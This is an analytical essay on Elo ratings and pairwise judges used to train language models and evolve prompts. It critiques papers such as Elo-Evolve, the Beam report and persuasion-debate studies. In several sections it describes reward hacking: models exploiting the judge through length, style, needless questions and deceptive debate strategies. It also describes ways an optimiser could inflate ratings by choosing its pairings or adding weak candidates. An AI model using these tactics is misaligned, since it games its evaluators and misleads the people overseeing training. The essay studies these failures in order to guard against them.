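*Elo-Evolve* had the best length-controlled result and tied for the best win rate. The paper concludes that Elo-based selection is better than a fixed opponent, and that a fixed opponent is better than separate scores. The table doesn't support the second conclusion, because separate scores beat two of the three fixed opponents on win rate and all three on the length-controlled measure.

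The lead over separate scores is also small, at 2.2 points for the win rate and 0.6 with length control. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The scores came from WorldPM, a reward model, whereas Qwen3-14B judged the matches. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the format from that of the evaluator, and neither can the paper's noise study of scores and comparisons.

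Comparing the scheduler with fixed opponents is a better test, because the judge is the same. Compared with using the best fixed opponent, Qwen2.5-32B, the scheduler did not improve the win rate, gained 2.5 points in length-controlled win rate, and scored slightly lower on MT-Bench. Its practical benefit may be that nobody has to find out in advance which opponent works best.

Closely matched opponents weren't essential either. After 300 steps, training against the much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a length-controlled result of 37.5, compared with 35.0 for *Elo-Evolve*, although *Elo-Evolve* was ahead by step 500. Training against Qwen2.5-7B, the model's starting version, gave an MT-Bench score of 8.05 at step 500, higher than any result in the table.

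### The fall at T = 20

The model reached its highest final Elo rating, about 2400, with T = 20, compared with 2300 at T = 200 and 2000 at T = 2000. But with T = 20, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 50.8 to 43.6 by step 900.

*Elo-Evolve* attributes the fall to a decline in Qwen3-8B, by then the only opponent. But Qwen3-8B couldn't get worse, because the program never trained the opponents and had stored all their responses before training began. The paper's evidence for the decline is a drop from 8.15 to 7.86 on MT-Bench. In its results table, these are the scores at steps 300 and 500 of the model trained against Qwen3-8B, not the scores of Qwen3-8B. The paper uses the same drop to explain why *Elo-Evolve* did worse on MT-Bench at step 500, so that explanation fails too.

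More plausibly, the model specialised in beating one opponent's stored responses. The models trained only against Qwen3-8B had win rates between 44.0 and 46.5, the lowest range for any of the three fixed opponents. At T = 20, the program used only Qwen3-8B from about step 600, and the win rate then fell to roughly the same level.

The model may instead have learned to exploit the judge, or the fall may be an accident of a single run. Matches between the saved models and the other two opponents could help to distinguish these explanations. If the model from step 900 did worse than an earlier one against Qwen2.5-14B but better against Qwen3-8B, specialisation would be the likely cause. If it did better against all three, exploitation of the judge would be the leading explanation.

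The high rating may partly result from the schedule. Suppose a model beats each of the three opponents 80% of the time. If it plays only Qwen3-8B, its rating settles at about 2241. If it plays all three equally often, its rating settles at about 2036, because wins against opponents with lower assigned ratings count for less. The same performance would therefore be rated 205 points higher at a low temperature.

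The T = 20 run suggests that the opponents' assigned ratings were too far apart. If they were accurate, the model's rating would not depend on the schedule in this way. The program switches to Qwen2.5-32B when the model's rating passes 1550, the midpoint between 1400 and 1700, and to Qwen3-8B when it passes 1850. The first switch came around step 500 and the second by step 600, so the model gained 200 points in its first 500 steps and another 300 in the next 100. The faster gain probably came from an opponent that was easier to beat than its rating implied, rather than from a sudden leap in ability.

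### Preferences without a single score

Verdicts can also train a model without a numerical reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, DPO with verdicts from the 32-billion-parameter judge raised a model's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions, from 18.3 to 55.4. With verdicts from GPT-4o, the score rose to 51.9. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that one hidden score per response explains all the preferences.

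Nash-style preference optimisation drops this assumption. It treats training as a game between two models, each trying to write the response that the judge prefers. The aim is a model π that does as well as possible against its most difficult opponent π′:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′)

At the solution, called a Nash equilibrium, no opponent can win more than half of its matches against π. This definition uses only win probabilities, so it still works when preferences form a cycle.

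For example, suppose response A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, C has the most wins and therefore the highest Bradley–Terry rating. A model trained to maximise that rating would always write C, and an opponent could beat it 70% of the time by always writing B. In the Nash solution, the model writes A with probability 2/7, B with probability 4/7 and C with probability 1/7. Every response wins half of its matches against this mixture. If the preferences did follow a single score, the solution would be to always write the highest-scoring response.

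The method still inherits the judge's biases, since the judge's preferences determine which responses win. It also needs the judge to compare new responses as the model changes, so a fixed set of judged pairs is not enough.

*Elo-Evolve* includes a comparison with one such method, Direct Nash Optimization. After training with the researchers' version, the model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 32.5, slightly below its 33.4 before training. This is a poor test of the Nash approach because the researchers compared the model's responses with those of a fixed opponent, Qwen2.5-14B, whereas the original method uses self-play.

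## How a rating depends on the rest of the population

An Elo rating summarises a candidate's results against the opponents it has met, so it can change when the pool changes, even if the candidate does not. Ratings can also rise simply because the optimiser removes losers and adds newcomers. Both effects can occur with an unbiased judge and no attempt to exploit the rating.

### Rock, paper and three scissors

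Suppose a pool contains three candidates called rock, paper and scissors. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each 90% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, each candidate wins half of its matches, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same rating.

Now add two more copies of scissors. Rock and paper are the same as before, but rock has three opponents that it usually beats, and paper has three that it usually loses to. In a round robin with one match per pair, the expected numbers of wins are:

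- Rock: 0.1 + 3 × 0.9 = 2.8
- Paper: 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.2
- Each scissors: 0.1 + 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0

The fit has to reproduce these totals. Strengths of 2 for rock, 1 for scissors and 1/2 for paper do so. Rock's expected wins, for example, are

3 × 2/(2 + 1) + 2/(2 + 1/2) = 2 + 0.8 = 2.8

A factor of 2 in strength is 400 log₁₀ 2, or about 120 Elo points, so rock is at +120, scissors at 0 and paper at −120. These ratings predict that rock will beat paper 80% of the time. The true figure is 10%, and adding more copies makes the error larger.

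| Copies of scissors | Rock's rating | Paper's rating | Predicted chance that rock beats paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | +72 | −72 | 70% |
| 3 | +120 | −120 | 80% |
| 10 | +257 | −257 | 95% |

An optimiser that discards the lowest-rated candidate would remove paper, the only one that usually beats rock. Rock would then take over the pool, and if the optimiser later rediscovered paper, it would give paper the highest rating. The pool can cycle like this indefinitely while every step looks like an improvement.

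In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out that copies of a weak opponent inflate a rating, and warn that this can cause problems when Elo guides selection in a population. Evolutionary optimisers routinely produce near-copies, because a successful prompt may have several children that differ from it by a sentence. RoboPhD penalises agents with identical predictions, but the penalty doesn't apply to a child whose predictions differ on one problem.

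### When one number per candidate is enough

Copies do no harm if the Bradley–Terry model describes the pool exactly. Balduzzi and colleagues give the condition for this. For any three candidates A, B and C, with p_AB the probability that A beats B,

ln(p_AB/p_BA) + ln(p_BC/p_CB) + ln(p_CA/p_AC) = 0

For rock, scissors and paper, the sum is 3 ln 9, or about 6.6.

The condition requires more than the absence of cycles. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A has to beat C about 69% of the time, because the odds multiply. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove in *On the Limitations of Elo* that Elo can fail even in some simple games without cycles.

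Even in a pool of three, Elo can rank a prompt below one that it usually beats. Suppose prompt A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A usually beats both of the others, but in a round robin B wins 1.40 matches on average and A only 1.15. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore puts B about 65 points above A. B is the better choice for winning against a mixed field, but Elo selects the wrong prompt if the aim is to find one that no other prompt usually beats. Bertrand and colleagues propose a different rating that recovers the order in such games, and report that it predicts results in real games considerably better than Elo.

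Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among Go programs in published results for seven versions of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. One version relied on a network that evaluates positions (the value network) and another on a network that proposes moves (the policy network). The last column comes from multidimensional Elo, their extension of Elo.

| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
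|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The extension gives each player i two extra numbers, x_i and y_i, alongside the rating r_i. With ratings in natural-log units, the probability that i beats j is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j))

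The extra numbers are coordinates on a plane, and the new term depends on the angle between the two players. Rock, scissors and paper fit this model exactly if all three have a rating of 0 and sit 120 degrees apart on a circle with a radius of 1.59.

The model fits the Go example better partly because it is flexible. It has three numbers for each of eight programs, with some constraints between them, and only 28 pairs to explain. It also doesn't give an optimiser what it most needs, an order for selection, because points on a plane don't provide one. Using r alone doesn't help, because in Balduzzi and colleagues' decomposition r is a player's average log-odds against the whole pool, so with three scissors in the pool, rock would be at +153 and paper at −153.

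### Cycles in the verdicts of language models

Language-model judges also produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the judges compared different models' responses to the same instructions.

Cycles appeared in verdicts on single instructions and were related to the judge's reasoning ability. They did not cancel out over many instructions, so whole models could also form cycles. As a result, when a leaderboard compares every model with one baseline, the ranking can depend on the choice of baseline.

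The study identifies position bias as a key cause of cycles in a judge's verdicts. Suppose three responses are equally good and the judge always picks the one it reads first. If it reads A before B, B before C, and C before A, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Judging each pair in both orders turns all three results into ties. For stronger judges, the study found that this reduced cycles more than choosing the order at random did.

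Rewording the judge's instructions seems to help less. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even GPT-4 is significantly intransitive as a judge, and an earlier attempt to reduce this with six prompt templates had limited success.

Some of these cycles are only noise. If coin flips decide the three matches among A, B and C, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. The transitivity violations that Tripathi and colleagues measured could therefore involve many close pairs that the judge would decide differently on another try. Repeating the comparisons removes such cycles but confirms real ones, such as rock, paper, scissors.

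*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends replacing the single baseline with a round robin and a Bradley–Terry fit, which agreed better with human rankings. This stops one baseline from determining the order, but the ratings still depend on which models take part, as the pool with three scissors shows.

### Ratings that rise on coin flips

Ratings can rise even if the verdicts contain no information at all. Suppose ten prompts start at 1000 with K = 32, play one match each, and a coin flip decides every match. The five winners end at 1016 and the five losers at 984. The optimiser keeps the five top-rated prompts and adds five newcomers at 1000, so the new average is

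(5 × 1016 + 5 × 1000) / 10 = 1008

The maximum is 1016. No prompt is better than before, and the newcomers may be no better than the prompts they replaced.

The matches leave the total at 10,000 points. The increase comes from replacing the losers, who hold 4,920 points, with newcomers, who bring in 5,000. If the process continues, the expected average is 1012 after the second generation and 1014 after the third. The maximum after two generations is at least 1031 in more than 99% of runs, because one of the first winners almost always wins again.

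The first generation's average would also be exactly 1008 if the judge always chose the better prompt, or always the worse one, so DEEVO's rising Elo curves are weak evidence of improvement.

A simulation with random verdicts shows how much of a rise in ratings comes from the replacement rule alone. It needs no model calls, because it only has to track the ratings. If the real ratings rise clearly faster than the simulated ones, the verdicts are probably consistent. But a judge that consistently prefers longer answers would also make the ratings rise faster.

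A flat curve is also ambiguous, because the maximum rating could stay close to 1000 even during rapid progress. If each generation's new prompts easily beat the older ones, few prompts would survive long enough to reach a high rating.

New matches between prompts from different generations give better evidence of improvement. If the final prompt wins 65 of 100 new matches against a first-generation prompt, the result is unlikely to be luck, since an equally good prompt would win at least 65 less than 1% of the time. The result shows improvement only by the judge's standard, and only against that opponent.

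### Cycling predators and prey

Long before anyone evolved prompts, researchers in evolutionary computation studied similar problems in competitive coevolution, where candidates evolve against opponents that are also evolving. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, used simple number games to show how intransitivity can make a population return to strategies it has already tried, even though each step looks like an improvement.

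In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano observed this in simulations of two small wheeled robots in a square arena. The predator had a camera, and the prey had only short-range sensors but could move twice as fast. The predator won if it touched the prey within 500 control steps. Each population had 100 robots, which evolved for 100 generations against the best opponents from the previous ten.

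The robots kept returning to the same four strategies:

1. Predators that chased their prey caught prey that stayed still.
2. Prey that moved fast escaped from these predators.
3. Predators that waited for prey to come close caught the fast-moving prey.
4. Prey that stayed still were safe from predators that waited, so chasing became useful again.

In Nolfi and Floreano's best run, the prey robots started moving fast in generation 21, stopped 15 generations later, and started again in generations 58 and 98. When Nolfi and Floreano tested each generation's best robots against the best opponents from every generation, average performance over ten runs did not improve.

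A robot's ordinary fitness could not have shown this, because the predators' win rate stays constant if predators and prey improve at the same rate, just as it does if neither improves. To distinguish the two cases, Cliff and Miller proposed in 1995 that each generation's champion play the champions of earlier generations. A long run needs many such matches, but a sample of the champions can be enough. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon used about every tenth champion from 500 generations, which cut the number of matches by a factor of 100.

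A player that beats its ancestors may still lose to opponents it has not met. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current opponents, earlier ones and new ones. They write that competitive coevolution experiments had not shown long-term progress against new opponents, and that cycling was the most common outcome. That judgement doesn't extend to all training by competition, since the Capture the Flag agents learned only from matches with one another and then beat people. Miconi and Channon recommend testing candidates against others from separate runs, which requires no human players but does require the resources for a second run.

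### When one side always wins

Selection also stops working if one side wins every match. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025), citing a 1998 paper by Ficici and Pollack, describes two outcomes that coevolution has to avoid, the collapse of one side and a stable state in which neither side innovates. Nolfi and Floreano give the example of a prey so efficient that no early predator can catch it. Every predator then scores zero, so selection cannot favour one over another.

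Elo ratings may not distinguish two prompts that both win almost every match. Suppose one prompt beats a fixed opponent 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their true ratings differ by about 400 points, but if each plays 12 matches against that opponent, there is an 88% chance that both win them all. Telling them apart in so few matches requires an opponent that sometimes beats them.

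In a single pool, this problem is less severe because the candidates also play one another and tend to be close in strength. Matching by rating also helps because it pairs candidates of similar strength. The problem becomes serious when the candidates play only anchors or, as in *Elo-Evolve*, only other models.

### Archives of past winners

One remedy for cycling is to keep old champions as opponents. Rosin and Belew introduced this technique in 1997 as the "hall of fame" and tested it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. The optimiser saves the best candidate from every generation, and new candidates play a sample of these saved champions. A strategy that beats only the current opponents therefore scores lower.

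The same paper proposed competitive fitness sharing, in which all the candidates that beat an opponent split the credit equally. In a population of one rock, one paper and three scissors, where the usual winner of each pairing always wins, paper gets a full point because it is the only candidate that beats rock. Each scissors gets a third of a point for beating paper, so paper ranks above scissors instead of last. Rock still gets three points for beating the three scissors, so sharing protects rare strengths but doesn't remove the advantage of meeting many copies of a weak opponent.

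Nolfi and Floreano repeated their experiment with ten opponents drawn at random from all earlier generations. The robots changed strategy less often and improved steadily against the champions of every generation. They also tended to do better than the original robots when both groups faced the same opponents, but their advantage was smaller than the steady improvement suggested.

The archive did not help in another version of the experiment, in which the prey also had a camera. Ordinary coevolution produced sustained improvement without the archive. Robots that evolved with the archive did even better against their own past champions, but tended to do worse than the ordinary robots when the two groups competed. This may be because candidates face less pressure to beat the latest opponents as the archive grows. Results varied a lot between runs.

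*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence from Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors try to crash one another in shared memory. A language model writes and edits the warriors. In each round, the system evolves a new warrior to defeat all the previous champions together, and those champions never change.

Kumar and colleagues tested the evolved warriors against human-written warriors that had played no part in the evolution. After a single round against one opponent, the warriors from different runs could together defeat or match 283 of the 294 human warriors, but a typical warrior defeated only about 28% of them. With more rounds and a growing archive, the warriors became more general. This is evidence of progress against new opponents, although the researchers selected warriors by their game results rather than by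 Elo ratings.

If all champions count equally, each new one has less influence than the last. The latest is one of ten opponents after ten rounds and one of 100 after 100 rounds. An archive of champions can also contain near-copies. If one style of prompt wins for 50 generations in a row, 50 similar prompts enter the archive, and any prompt that beats this style gets an inflated rating. Keeping only champions that differ in their results against other prompts would reduce the problem.

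### Anchors

An archive keeps growing, so ratings against it are not strictly comparable over time. Anchors avoid this problem. If all candidates play the same anchors equally often, copies in the pool can't change a candidate's expected rating, and replacing candidates doesn't add points to those that remain.

A rating against an anchor only measures the ability to beat that anchor. If paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, each 90% of the time, and rock is the only anchor, with a rating of 1000, then paper gets 1382 and scissors gets 618. An optimiser that replaced scissors with paper would report a gain of about 763 points, even though scissors usually beats paper. If all three were anchors at 1000, they would get equal ratings.

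The anchors should therefore differ in their strengths and weaknesses, like the cycle of three football teams that Liu and colleagues used as fixed opponents.

Anchors also become too weak as candidates improve. The designer can then add stronger ones, but must first rate them against the old anchors. Any error in those ratings carries over to every later rating. If the old and new anchors test different skills, no number of calibration matches will make the two scales fully equivalent.

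### Nash averaging and clones

Liu and colleagues chose their anchors by Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues developed so that adding copies of a candidate would not change the ratings. The method treats the table of results as a game in which two players each pick a candidate, and each player's payoff is the log-odds that their candidate beats the other's. A candidate's rating is its average payoff against the game's Nash equilibrium, a mixture of candidates that no candidate beats on average.

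With one rock, one paper and one scissors, each gets a weight of 1/3 in the mixture. With three scissors, rock and paper keep their weights and each scissors gets 1/9. Every candidate's rating is 0 in both cases, so the extra copies don't change the ratings. Other mixtures, such as giving one scissors the whole third, are also equilibria. Nash averaging chooses the most even one, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that this choice is unique in games of this kind.

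A tie between rock, paper and scissors is less useful to an optimiser than to a leaderboard, because it doesn't show which candidate to develop. One option is to use the weights as the candidates' probabilities of becoming a parent. The three scissors candidates would then share a probability of one third, and paper would no longer be at risk of elimination. However, candidates outside the mixture would never become parents, even if they were almost as good as those in it.

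Nash averaging also needs much more data than Elo. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 matches, so the 45 pairs among ten prompts would take 4,500 matches, while a full DEEVO run has 25. When one side wins every match, as with the policy network and Zen, the log-odds are infinite, so the designer has to adjust the results before applying Nash averaging.

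The weights can change abruptly when results are close. Suppose A and B both beat all the other candidates, and A beats B 51% of the time. A should get all the weight, so every other candidate's rating should depend only on its results against A. But if A and B play 100 matches, B has a nearly 40% chance of winning more than half, which would move all the weight to B. A candidate that does well against A but badly against B could then lose its high rating because of a few verdicts in the matches between A and B.

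A rating is clone-invariant if adding a copy of a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' ratings. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) lists this as a strength of game-theoretic ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends clone-invariant rating to games with more than two players and games where one player's gain isn't another's loss. An earlier extension of Nash averaging to such games did not guarantee clone invariance. Nash averaging is sufficient when two prompts compete for a single verdict, because one prompt's win is the other's loss.

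The guarantee of clone invariance applies to exact copies whose win rates are known exactly. Children in an evolutionary run are usually near-copies, and luck affects each one's results differently. If three nearly identical prompts each play a few matches, the luckiest may get most of the weight. A strategy with many near-copies therefore has more chances to look strong, even under a clone-invariant rating.

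## How an optimiser can raise its rating without improving

A candidate's rating can rise because the candidate got better at the task, but also because its style appeals to the judge, its opponents' ratings are too high, or it was the luckiest of many similar entries. An optimiser that keeps the highest-rated candidates therefore keeps those that benefited from a flaw in the rating along with those that improved, even if nobody intends this.

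### Selection for style

Suppose a judge's verdicts depend on a candidate's quality, worth q rating points, and on its style, worth s points. The candidate's rating then estimates q + s. If quality and style vary independently among new candidates, following normal curves with standard deviations σ_q and σ_s, the average share of a rating gain that comes from style is

σ_s² / (σ_q² + σ_s²)

If the standard deviations of quality (σ_q) and style (σ_s) are both 30, style accounts for half of the gain in rating. Improvements in quality usually become rarer as a run goes on. If σ_q falls to 10 while σ_s stays at 30, style accounts for 90% of the gain, and the rating keeps rising although the candidates have almost stopped improving.

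Quality can fall while the rating rises. If padding an answer lowers its rating by 20 points through lost quality but raises it by 55 points through style, the padded version rates 35 points higher than the original and wins 55% of their matches.

This problem predates pairwise rewards for language models. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which they used in place of human judges. When they optimised a language model's outputs against a small reward model, the score from that model kept rising, but the score from the larger model rose and then fell.

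### How a habit spreads during training

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an equation for how fast a habit spreads when GRPO changes a model's weights. Reflection, the company that built Beam, borrowed the idea from population genetics. Let π be the share of responses that show the habit, and let their rewards be on average g standard deviations above those of the other responses to the same prompt. The log-odds of the habit, L = ln(π/(1 − π)), then change at the rate

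dL/dt = 2c g π(1 − π)

where c is a constant of the training set-up. The factor π(1 − π) is small when the habit is rare, because few responses provide anything to learn from. If g stays constant, growing from 1% to 10% of responses takes about three and a half times as long as growing from 10% to 90%. A run can therefore look healthy for a long time before a bad habit spreads quickly.

Reflection estimated c from one finished run, and measured π and g from a few dozen groups of responses before training. The same approach predicted the gain in each part of the reward, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. It also predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection used such forecasts to change the rewards and filters that would have encouraged rigid templates and unnecessary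 formatting. The method requires a habit that already appears in some responses and a grader that can detect it, so it can't predict an exploit nobody has thought of.

### Three versions of the Beam recipe

The training to improve Beam's conversations used a judge to compare every response in a GRPO group with the same anchor response, which another model had written in advance. The judge applied nine criteria, such as correctness, focus and tone, and gave one of five verdicts, from strongly against the new response to strongly in favour. The program converted the verdict to a reward between 0 and 1. The anchor kept the same position, first or second, in every comparison for a prompt, so a constant preference for one position affected the whole group equally and cancelled out of the advantages.

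Reflection found that pairwise verdicts worked better than the alternatives. Separate scores used only about a quarter of the reward range within a group, while rewards based on the strength of the judge's preference came close to the maximum even when a response was barely better than the anchor.

Pairwise verdicts didn't prevent exploitation. With the first version of the recipe, the model's rating peaked early and then collapsed as it exploited its judge. With the second version, which used stronger judges and anchors, the rating levelled off early. With the third, which also corrected known exploits, the rating improved throughout training.

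Reflection could see the collapse because it tracked progress on a separate in-house arena, where another judge compared each version of Beam with six models of different strengths on 455 prompts. The two judges weren't fully independent, since both used the nine criteria and Reflection calibrated both on human labels.

One of the exploits started in another part of the training, where some tasks required Beam to ask a simulated user for missing information. Beam then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. To stop this, Reflection added two graders. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering. Reflection weighted each penalty according to how often people agreed with the grader. It also subtracted a penalty proportional to the answer's length, because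 the judge favoured longer responses.

The judge needed regular recalibration. Every two weeks, people compared responses from the latest versions of Beam with those of other models on 200 to 300 prompts. At first, coverage, meaning how fully a response addressed the request, influenced their preferences most. As Beam improved, focus became more important. A judge calibrated only on the early labels would probably have kept rewarding thoroughness after people had come to prefer concise answers.

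The final result is evidence that a pairwise reward can work under this much supervision. Beam's arena rating predicted that it would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, another open model, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. This agreement covers only one opponent. Five people also labelled each pair, but Reflection averaged only the three who agreed most, which makes human opinion look more consistent than it is.

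Models can also exploit other rewards. To teach Beam to admit when it didn't know a fact, Reflection first used a five-level reward that depended partly on how confident an answer sounded. The model learned to exploit the judge's reliance on wording. Reflection then switched to a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer.

### The 300-word rule

*Elo-Evolve* relies on its cut-off at 300 extra words to stop the model from exploiting the judge by writing longer answers. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates during training, with the ordinary rate first in each cell and the length-controlled rate second. Before training, the two were almost equal, at 33.4 and 33.6.

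| Training | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only against Llama-3.1-70B | 43.5 / 36.2 | 46.6 / 35.4 | 47.8 / 31.9 |
| Only against Qwen3-8B | 44.0 / 35.9 | 44.2 / 32.6 | 46.5 / 34.3 |
| Only against Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.5 / 37.2 | 39.8 / 37.5 | 37.6 / 35.7 |
| *Elo-Evolve* | 46.2 / 36.1 | 48.1 / 35.0 | 51.2 / 38.0 |
| GRPO with separate scores | 41.3 / 35.0 | 47.8 / 33.2 | 49.0 / 37.4 |

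Against Llama-3.1-70B, the model's ordinary win rate kept rising while its length-controlled win rate fell. After 500 steps, the ordinary rate was 14 percentage points higher than before training, and the length-controlled rate was slightly lower. The cut-off evidently didn't stop the model from gaining through length. A response can be up to 300 words longer than its opponent's without penalty, and a longer response from the opponent raises the limit.

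The gap stayed at about two points or less in training against the much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B, possibly because an easy opponent puts less pressure on the model to win by other means. The model trained on separate scores also developed a large gap, so a preference for length isn't specific to comparisons.

A proportional penalty like Beam's applies to every word, but its size has to match the judge's bias towards length. If ten extra words raise the chance of winning by one percentage point, a penalty of 0.001 per word cancels the advantage. A smaller penalty leaves some of the advantage, while a larger one rewards answers that are too short.

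### Persuasion Elo against truth Elo

Persuasiveness is harder to penalise than length because good arguments are also persuasive. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* tests whether selecting for persuasion makes debates less accurate. Two debaters read a short story and argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge that hasn't read the story picks an answer. The same Qwen2.5 model argues both sides, judges the debates and writes new strategies.

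The search starts with 35 strategies in seven families, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. Each generation plays a Swiss tournament. In every match, each strategy argues for both the right and the wrong answer, and speaks both first and second. The program discards the lower-rated half of each family, and the model writes new strategies based on the survivors. In a family of deliberately inept strategies, the program discards the higher-rated half instead.

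Persuasion Elo rewards a strategy for convincing the judge, whichever answer it defends, while truth Elo rewards a team of two if the judge picks the right answer. The table covers the 15 highest-rated candidates from each version after 20 generations. For three model sizes, it gives their accuracy on the training questions minus their accuracy on new questions, in percentage points, so a positive number means that accuracy was lower on new questions.

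| Training questions | 7B, persuasion | 7B, truth | 32B, persuasion | 32B, truth | 72B, persuasion | 72B, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 | 4.7 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

The gap was lower with persuasion in 10 of the 12 settings. The researchers conclude that competition to persuade produces more transferable reasoning, but a small gap doesn't show this. Persuasion Elo never uses the correct answers, so selection can't directly favour strategies that happen to suit the training answers. Strategies chosen at random would also have an average gap of about zero if the two sets of questions were equally difficult. A gap well below zero mainly suggests that the new questions were easier, not that the reasoning was better.

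The advantage also mostly disappears with more data. The persuasion gap averaged 8.5 points lower than the truth gap with three training questions, but only 0.7 points lower with 100. The published confidence intervals come from resampling, which can't show how much the three-question result depends on luck.

The researchers describe the fitness function as the only difference between the two versions, but the instructions for writing new strategies also differed. These instructions called for a more persuasive prompt in one version and a pair of more truth-seeking prompts in the other. The comparison therefore tests two complete methods rather than two fitness functions.

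Accuracy on new questions is better evidence, and on this measure optimising for persuasion often matched or exceeded optimising for truth. In one setting, with the 7B model and ten questions, a strategy's persuasion rating correlated at 0.89 with the judge's accuracy on new questions. This correlation includes the inept family, which makes a high value easier to reach because even a crude rating can separate incoherent arguments from competent ones.

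These results suggest that selecting for persuasion need not reduce accuracy. A strategy gains as much rating from winning with the wrong answer as with the right one, so accuracy can rise only if better arguments help the right side more. The debate format may have given the right side this advantage, because every debater faced an opponent who had read the same story and could expose false claims. A judge that reads two separate answers without a debate lacks this protection.

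The study also contains signs of exploitation. In a run with the 7B model and 100 questions, rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. In a bachelor's thesis on the same experiments, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, Reedi adds that overall progress had levelled off by then. One would expect style and tricks to account for more of the remaining gains at that stage, though a change of leader over two generations could also be noise.

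In a published example, the deception strategies began as short instructions such as "You invent data". By the last generation, most told the debater to pose as a leading expert and claim that others in the field agreed. Strategies also became longer, growing from about ten words to more than 200 in the rationality family of one run. The judge's preference for long text is unlikely to be the main reason for this growth, because the instructions limited each argument to 150 words. The researchers warn against making persuasion the only objective, since doing so can encourage deception. They tested only one family of models, on reading comprehension, with a judge that had no training for the task.

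### Overrated opponents

A candidate gains points whenever it does better than the ratings predict. If an opponent's rating is too high, the prediction is too low. Suppose a candidate with a correct rating of 1000 meets opponents that are equally strong but have ratings of 1100. Its expected score is 0.36, but it wins half of the matches. With K = 32, its average gain in the first match is

32 × (0.5 − 0.36) = 4.5 points

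The gain shrinks as the candidate's rating approaches 1100. After 12 matches against different opponents of this kind, the candidate's rating is about 43 points higher, although the candidate hasn't improved.

An optimiser that could choose its opponents could raise its rating by repeating the pairings that had raised it before, without knowing which ratings were wrong. With K = 32, ratings fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 53 points, so the most overrated of ten equally strong opponents is rated about 82 points too high on average. Cycles offer larger gains. If one candidate beats another with the same rating 90% of the time, it gains an average of 12.8 points in their first match.

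An optimiser that controls who enters the pool can also raise ratings this way, because newcomers usually start at a fixed rating. Suppose a new child is 100 points weaker than the rest of the pool but starts at the pool's average, and plays 12 matches, three against each of four members. With K = 32, the child loses about 41 points and each of the four members gains about 10. If the program then discards the child, the members keep those points and outrank equally strong members that haven't played a weak newcomer.

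This can happen by accident in any run where most edits make a candidate worse. An optimiser that could add weak candidates on purpose could also control which members benefited. It could also raise a chosen candidate's rating by adding near-copies of an opponent that the candidate beats, as happened with rock in the pool with three scissors.

The optimiser should therefore control neither the pairing nor the pool. The designer can set the rules for pairing and for admitting newcomers before the run, and prevent the model that writes the candidates from changing them. Random pairing gives all candidates the same chance of meeting an overrated opponent. A batch fit also helps, because it re-estimates the opponents' ratings from all their matches instead of treating their current values as correct.

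Researchers should also avoid choosing a schedule by the final rating it produces. In *Elo-Evolve*, selecting by final rating would have meant choosing the low-temperature run, whose win rate on AlpacaEval collapsed.

### The best of many entries

If ten variants are equally good and each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. More generally, if the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest rating among N equally good variants will be too high by c_N σ on average, where c_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. With about 100 matches per variant, the standard deviation is 35 points.

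| Variants | c_N | Apparent gain, error of 10 points | Apparent gain, error of 35 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 | 30 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 54 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 70 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 79 |

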